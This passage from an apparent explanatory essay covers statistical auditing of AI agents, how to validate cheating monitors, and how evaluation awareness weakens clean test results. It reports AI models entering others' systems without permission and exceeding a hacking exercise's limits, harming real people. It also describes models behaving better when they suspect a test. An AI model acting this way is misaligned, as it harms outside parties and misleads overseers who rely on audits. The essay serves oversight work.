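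The overseer should also test the auditors on runs with known faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for a monitor that looks for cheating, using examples people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A person should also confirm each reported fault. If 1% of runs are faulty and 5% of sound runs trigger a false alarm, 299 audits will produce about 15 false alarms and three real findings.

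Random audits are poor at finding very rare events, but they can test the assumptions behind a targeted search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of Claude entering other organisations' systems without permission. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth case. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

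A random sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed the fourth case. But if at least 1% of the transcripts Anthropic left out involved internet access, checking 299 of the left-out transcripts at random would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing that the search was too narrow.

### When a model suspects a test

The arithmetic holds only if models behave the same way whether or not someone is checking. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so if it suspects a test in 96% of audits, nearly all of those audits may overstate how well it usually behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

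In the worst case, a model that suspects a test always behaves well, so only the other 4% of audits can reveal a fault. The 299 audits are then worth about 12:

| Audits in which suspicion hides any fault | Chance that 299 audits reveal a 1% fault rate | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 299 |
| 43% | 82% | 525 |
| 96% | 11% | 7,488 |

If the model suspects a test in 96% of audits, 299 clean results would be compatible with a fault rate of up to 25% when it does not suspect one.

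The worst case probably exaggerates the problem, since a model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. The 43% in the table was measured in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in that share of the audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so the true discount on a clean audit could be smaller than the table suggests.

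Suspicion that a setting is simulated can accompany worse behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a recreation of the exercise in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is simulated.

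An overseer should therefore act on a fault found in a test but give less weight to a clean result. Improvements between model versions should be treated with the same caution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognised the evaluation.

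Drawing the random sample from finished work avoids much of this problem, because the agent can't know which runs someone will audit. It may still suspect a test during ordinary work, but if it does so equally often in audited and unaudited runs, the sample reflects how it normally behaves. Specially built tests lack this advantage, because the agent may recognize that the task is artificial.

The overseer can compare built tests with audits of real work on similar tasks. If 299 tests find no faults and 299 audits find six, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The overseer should then stop counting the clean tests as evidence of safety and look for what made them recognisable.
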